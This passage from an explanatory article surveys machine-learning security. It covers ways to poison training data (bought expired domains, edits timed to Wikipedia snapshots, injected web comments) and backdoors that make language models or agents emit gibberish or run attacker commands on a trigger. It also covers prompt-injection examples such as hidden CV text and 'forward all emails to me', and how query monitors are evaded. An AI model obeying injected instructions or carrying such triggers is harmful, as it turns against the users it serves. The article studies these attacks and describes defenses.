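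Carlini and colleagues tested this harder version on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. The 40,000 images that $60 would buy are 40 times as many as these tests used, although cheap domains won't always come with suitable captions.

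### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second attack in the 2023 paper works on sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site, so they train on the complete copies it publishes instead. It copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false statement is on a page when the copying program arrives, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Editors undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes, so an edit is unlikely to reach a training set unless it is made shortly before the page is copied.

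The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given Wikipedia article. A full copy takes nearly a day, and the program works through the articles in a fixed order at about the same speed each time, so an article copied nine hours into the last snapshot will probably be copied about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the moment to within about 30 minutes. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to undo it. Allowing for both risks, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

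These figures leave out Wikipedia's other protections. The site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, so Carlini and colleagues thought poisoning on that scale was unlikely. They based their estimate only on public edit histories because they thought it would be unethical to test the attack with real edits.

### Hashes and delays

Cryptographic hashes, a standard tool in computer security, stop the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different hash. If the dataset lists each image's hash beside its address, the downloading program can discard every image that no longer matches.

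Checking hashes also discards images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 versions. Checking hashes would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

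Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Hashes help only if programs check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

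The researchers proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. The other is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. In the edit histories, editors had undone 50% of malicious edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. Neither change would stop an attacker who picks articles few people watch or writes something that looks fine to a human reader. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to its snapshots.

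General web crawls are harder to protect. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many language models train on, has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, including Carlini, found that at least one kind of attack does not need more poisoned documents to work on larger language models. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%, which implied that the number of poisoned documents would have to grow because larger models train on more text.

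For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. Standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, and the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

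The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Under the old assumption that an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, the attack would have needed roughly 155,000 such documents.

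Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. In addition, ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to teach the model a different response. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned a chat model's fine-tuning data to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

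Gibberish is about the easiest behavior to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the German test, more training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic also noted that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting a page into a training set, not by the number of documents they needed, because anyone who could get one page in could make it longer.

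The percentage still matters if an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. They found that

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. So a fixed number of corrupted documents should do less and less general damage as the dataset grows, even if it is enough to plant a trigger.

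### Reaching the training set in 2026

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, and nearly all the rest come from general web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison crawled pages through their comment sections. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the usual processing. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a randomly chosen page a 0.13% chance of carrying an inserted comment into the training data.

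At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could achieve. But 250 comments would probably not be enough, because they averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of the false claims in plain prose survived.

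### Whether the poison lasts

Results differ on whether poison survives later training. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favor one company over its rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini coauthored, found that larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the original training text, not the data used in later training. With 0.1% of that text poisoned, one trigger made the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts. The rate was 52% for the middle model and 93% for the largest (4 billion weights). A different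 trigger worked on only about 10% of prompts for the largest model.

The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because the planted behaviors and the ways of measuring them were different. Neither study shows that 250 documents would be enough for a serious attack on a finished product. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% was about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, their attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

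Attackers deliver poisoned data through weaknesses of the web that existed long before these models. Criminals had already bought expired domains to spread malware through websites that still loaded code from them. A defender can check for some of these attacks by comparing a hash or looking up who owns a domain. It is much harder to check whether a model has been poisoned, because nobody can tell from its billions of numbers which triggers it responds to. Ordinary testing doesn't help much, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. The largest poisoned models in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and asking a person to approve anything risky.

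## Do these failures have a counterpart in ordinary software security?

Researchers disagree about how much of machine-learning security is new, and Carlini has given arguments for both sides. He thinks machine-learning defenses are far weaker than defenses elsewhere in security, but he also says his attacks reuse older ideas.

### Automatic attacks and one-bit defenses

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he had been surprised, as a security researcher, by how much easier it is to find failures in an image classifier than bugs in ordinary software. Gradient descent finds a classifier's failures almost automatically, but nobody can run it on a compiled C++ program, so people have to hunt for the program's bugs one by one. This ought to help defenders of machine-learning systems, who can attack their own model before anyone else does. Carlini said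 he could tell within two days whether a new image defense worked, yet researchers kept publishing defenses that he could break by changing a line of code or less.

He overstated the contrast a little. Software engineers already had fuzzers, programs that feed another program millions of odd inputs and watch for a crash. But fuzzing gives little indication that an input is close to causing a crash, while a gradient shows which way to change every pixel to cause an error. Repair differs more than discovery does. A programmer who finds a bug can often fix it by rewriting a few lines. A misread image results from the combined effect of millions of weights, and nobody knows which ones to change.

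In the January 2025 interview on Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini compared the fields in bits of security. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the defense provides

$$b=-\log_2 p$$

bits. One bit means that the attack fails half the time, and zero bits means that it always works. Carlini gave cryptography 128 bits, systems security about 20, and the best image defenses one. His examples from systems security included the stack canary, a secret number that a program keeps in memory and checks for signs of tampering. An attacker who overwrites that part of memory has to guess the number.

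The comparison comes from David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, who showed a version of it in a keynote talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credited Evans and added the point at which each field considers a defense broken:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if the chance reaches |
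|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ (certainty) |

By this measure, the leading CIFAR-10 model, with 73.71% accuracy under attack, provides $-\log_2 0.2629\approx1.9$ bits. To reach 20 bits, it could misclassify only about one image in a million. That is unrealistic, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% on the same test, or only 3.3 bits.

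The figures also measure different things, so although the gap between them is real and enormous, its exact size means little. The cryptography figure is roughly the chance of guessing a secret key in a single try. The image-classifier figure is the share of images on which a thorough attack works, so an attacker who can choose the image may succeed every time. An earlier version of the table, in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017), also gave different numbers for machine learning.

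### Why language models are harder still

*Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), which Carlini coauthored, argues that the move from image classifiers to language models has made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Everyone agrees that a program has a bug if it writes outside its own memory, and that a classifier is wrong if it labels a cat as guacamole, but there is no such standard for a "harmful" answer. Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. Researchers cap the changes to an image so that the cat still looks like a cat, but a developer wants a language model to withhold bomb instructions whatever the prompt is. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the language model. Allowing this for a classifier would be pointless, because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

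Attackers and testers also lose most of the help they got from gradients, because a token can't be shifted slightly in the right direction and "harmful" has no formula to differentiate. A common workaround is to search for a prompt that makes the answer likely to begin with "Sure, I can help you with that." Rando and colleagues found that people still outdid automated methods, using tricks such as role-play and long conversations. Defenders therefore train their models mainly against attacks they already know.

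To score an attack, researchers often ask another language model whether the attacked model's answer was harmful. Many of these judges count anything except a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss everything the judge misses. Companies also change commercial models without notice, so a team that repeats a test may be testing a different system.

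Some researchers think this difficulty is a good sign, because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues see value in demonstrating real dangers, but they think researchers who can't solve small, well-defined problems have little hope of solving vague ones.

Another objection is that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, should be easier to stop than adversarial images. A classifier must still output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole, whereas a language model never needs to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split the request into innocent-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that the average attack may have become harder while the best attacks still work.

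They are also wary of relying on layers of filters around the model, because complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Carlini recommends safeguards outside the model, so this is best read as a warning about safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

The paper makes an exception for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker's goal is often clear, for example to make the model send an unauthorized email, so one can check whether the attack succeeded.

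### Attacks borrowed from cryptography

Thomas Ptacek, a host of the podcast who once worked with Carlini, compared the theft of a language model's last layer to a padding-oracle attack, and Carlini agreed. A padding oracle is a server that reveals whether a decrypted message ends correctly. In the encryption mode called CBC, the sender cuts a message into blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and fills up the last one. If one byte is missing, the sender adds a byte with the value 1. If two are missing, the sender adds two bytes with the value 2, and so on. To decrypt block $C_i$, the server computes

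$$P_i=D(C_i)\oplus C_{i-1}.$$

$D$ is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ is "exclusive or", an operation on bits that cancels out if applied twice with the same number.

Someone who intercepts the message can't compute $D$ but can alter $C_{i-1}$. The attacker tries values for its last byte until the server stops returning a padding error. The decrypted block then almost certainly ends in 1. If $g$ is the value that worked and $c$ was the original one, the last byte of the real message is $g\oplus1\oplus c$. The attacker then tries for an ending of 2, 2 to find the byte before it. Recovering a 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries and doesn't reveal the key.

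The slower method of stealing a model's last layer is similar. Carlini's example is a model that completes "My name is" with "Nicholas". If it still does so when the attacker lowers that token's logit by 10, but not by 20, then the gap between that logit and the next highest is between 10 and 20, and further queries narrow the range. Each answer reveals little, but the attacker can use it to choose the next query.

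Carlini said there were "no new ideas" in such work, because he sees an idea in one area and tries it in another. He called his attack on small networks almost identical to one from differential cryptanalysis, the subject of his high-school thesis, which studies how small changes to a cipher's input affect its output. He also isn't surprised that these attacks succeed. Cryptographers spent decades designing functions that hide their key from people who can choose the inputs, and a neural network is unlikely to have that property by accident.

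Evans traced adversarial examples as far back as the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift when it was really an invading army. Deception is an old problem, but that doesn't mean the old remedies work on models.

The remedy Carlini recommended in the interview, at least, is traditional. Developers should assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing and build the system around it so that the mistake does no harm. He is willing to run a chatbot's code after reading it, but would not send its output straight to a command line with administrator rights.

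### Securing the whole system

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, doubts that most attackers will bother with the model. In his May 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, he argued that it would be far easier to break into the computer and swap the labels for "stop sign" and "speed limit" than to use stickers to make a classifier mistake one sign for the other. Attackers usually get around good cryptography in the same way, through the surrounding software.

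This argument is convincing for model theft. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer of OpenAI's models by querying them, while someone who broke into the right server could copy every layer. The argument is less convincing for attacks that need no break-in. Schneier conceded that such attacks use the system as its owner intended, which makes them safer for the attacker than hacking, and that they may spread more easily. Prompt injection fits that description well.

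He also expected machine-learning security to settle down, as cryptography did after a chaotic period in the 1990s. Carlini had already questioned that parallel in his 2019 slides, which compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical foundation in the 1940s. Carlini's gloomier comparison has been more accurate so far, since image defenses have plateaued and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

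Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they argue that the difficulties are "in many ways not unique to ML", because security engineers also deal with unpredictable bugs and huge programs that nobody fully understands. Many of the weaknesses they found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the system, so locking them out after a few suspicious inputs would help.

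Yet much of their paper describes standard practices that don't transfer well. Programmers reject invalid inputs, but it is hard to define an invalid image for a car that must obey real stop signs and ignore printed ones. Publishing a program's design invites useful scrutiny, but publishing a model's weights also lets attackers compute its gradients. Models are slow to update because other code may depend on the old model's pattern of outputs. Evtimov and colleagues found it quicker to leave the model alone and update a set of guards around it. Their evidence supports the critics' view of where to put defenses, but not the idea that a model is just another complicated program.

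In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for letting attackers query a model without limit while not allowing defenders to detect the attack. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model 100 times with each of two methods. The gradient attack needed about 21 queries on average and the black-box attack about 72. Successive queries were nearly identical, so a monitor that stored the last 50 queries detected 93 of the gradient attacks and 87 of the black-box attacks.

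The monitor was easy to evade once attackers knew about it. When they sent 35 rounds of harmless images between rounds of the gradient attack, its success rate rose from 7% to 25%, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps brought it close to 100%. They note that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates the monitor's memory will get caught.

A more basic problem is that an attacker with a copy of the weights doesn't need to query the defender's model to prepare an attack. Without a copy, the attacker can prepare an image on a different model and send it once. Carlini said in the interview that such an image fools the defender's model perhaps 10 to 50% of the time. Monitoring queries takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't stop an attack prepared without querying the defender's model.

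### Flaws that nobody can patch

The critics say less about what happens after someone finds a flaw. In *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) compares learned flaws to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to fix, rather than to ordinary software bugs. Retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack, and protection against one attack may not work against a slightly different one. Lohn agrees with the critics about the remedy, though. For example, a sticker on a stop sign does little harm if the car also uses a laser to detect crossing traffic.

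Prompt injection has the clearest counterpart because it closely resembles SQL injection. In that attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers have learned to prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the text separately so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

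In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A recruiter might ask a language model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one series of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train the model to favor the recruiter's instruction, but nothing inside it enforces a separation between that instruction and the text of the CV.

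David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The article recommends limiting those privileges with ordinary code. A model that reads emails from strangers, for example, should have only the privileges a stranger would have.

Two 2025 papers that Carlini coauthored support this advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system built around an unmodified model.

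CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address, fetches the document and sends it. The second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't send anything or call any other tool. If an attacker has hidden "forward all emails to me" in the notes, that text can't add a step to the program because the program has already been written.

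The attacker might still trick the second model into extracting the wrong address. The interpreter therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against fixed rules before each action. If an action would send a private document to an unapproved address, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user first. Security engineers have long controlled data flow in ordinary programs this way.

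CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as email and banking. An undefended system completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

The guarantee covers only actions, so an injected instruction can still make the assistant summarize an email falsely. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who see too many requests for approval may start to accept them all. CaMeL handles requests like "do whatever this email asks" poorly, because the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps. Still, it works outside the model and provides much of the separation between instructions and data that a parameterized query provides in a database. Ordinary software security therefore offers a partial solution to prompt injection, at least where a developer can specify exactly which actions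 to forbid.

### Finding software bugs without people

The contrast in Carlini's 2024 talk depended on people having to find software bugs by hand. He had already suspected that this would change. In slides for a talk the year before, he changed the open-source saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" to "given enough ML eyeballs" (Carlini, 2023).

In February 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in a library for making GIF images, which was written as if compressed data could never be larger than the original. The model used the details of the compression method to construct an exception. In April, Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw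 in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

These models find bugs by reading code, predicting where it might fail and testing the prediction, much as a human expert would, rather than by following a gradient. They can do this across thousands of projects. Finding bugs in ordinary software no longer depends on people, so automatic discovery is no longer unique to machine learning. Easier bug finding also strengthens Schneier's argument, because the servers that store a model's weights run ordinary software.

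AI can also help programmers prove that a program has no bugs of a given kind. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof-checking language Lean, described an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every input the theorem allows. The proof was possible because the programmers could state exactly what a compressor must do. Nobody has written a comparable statement for a model that must never give a harmful answer.
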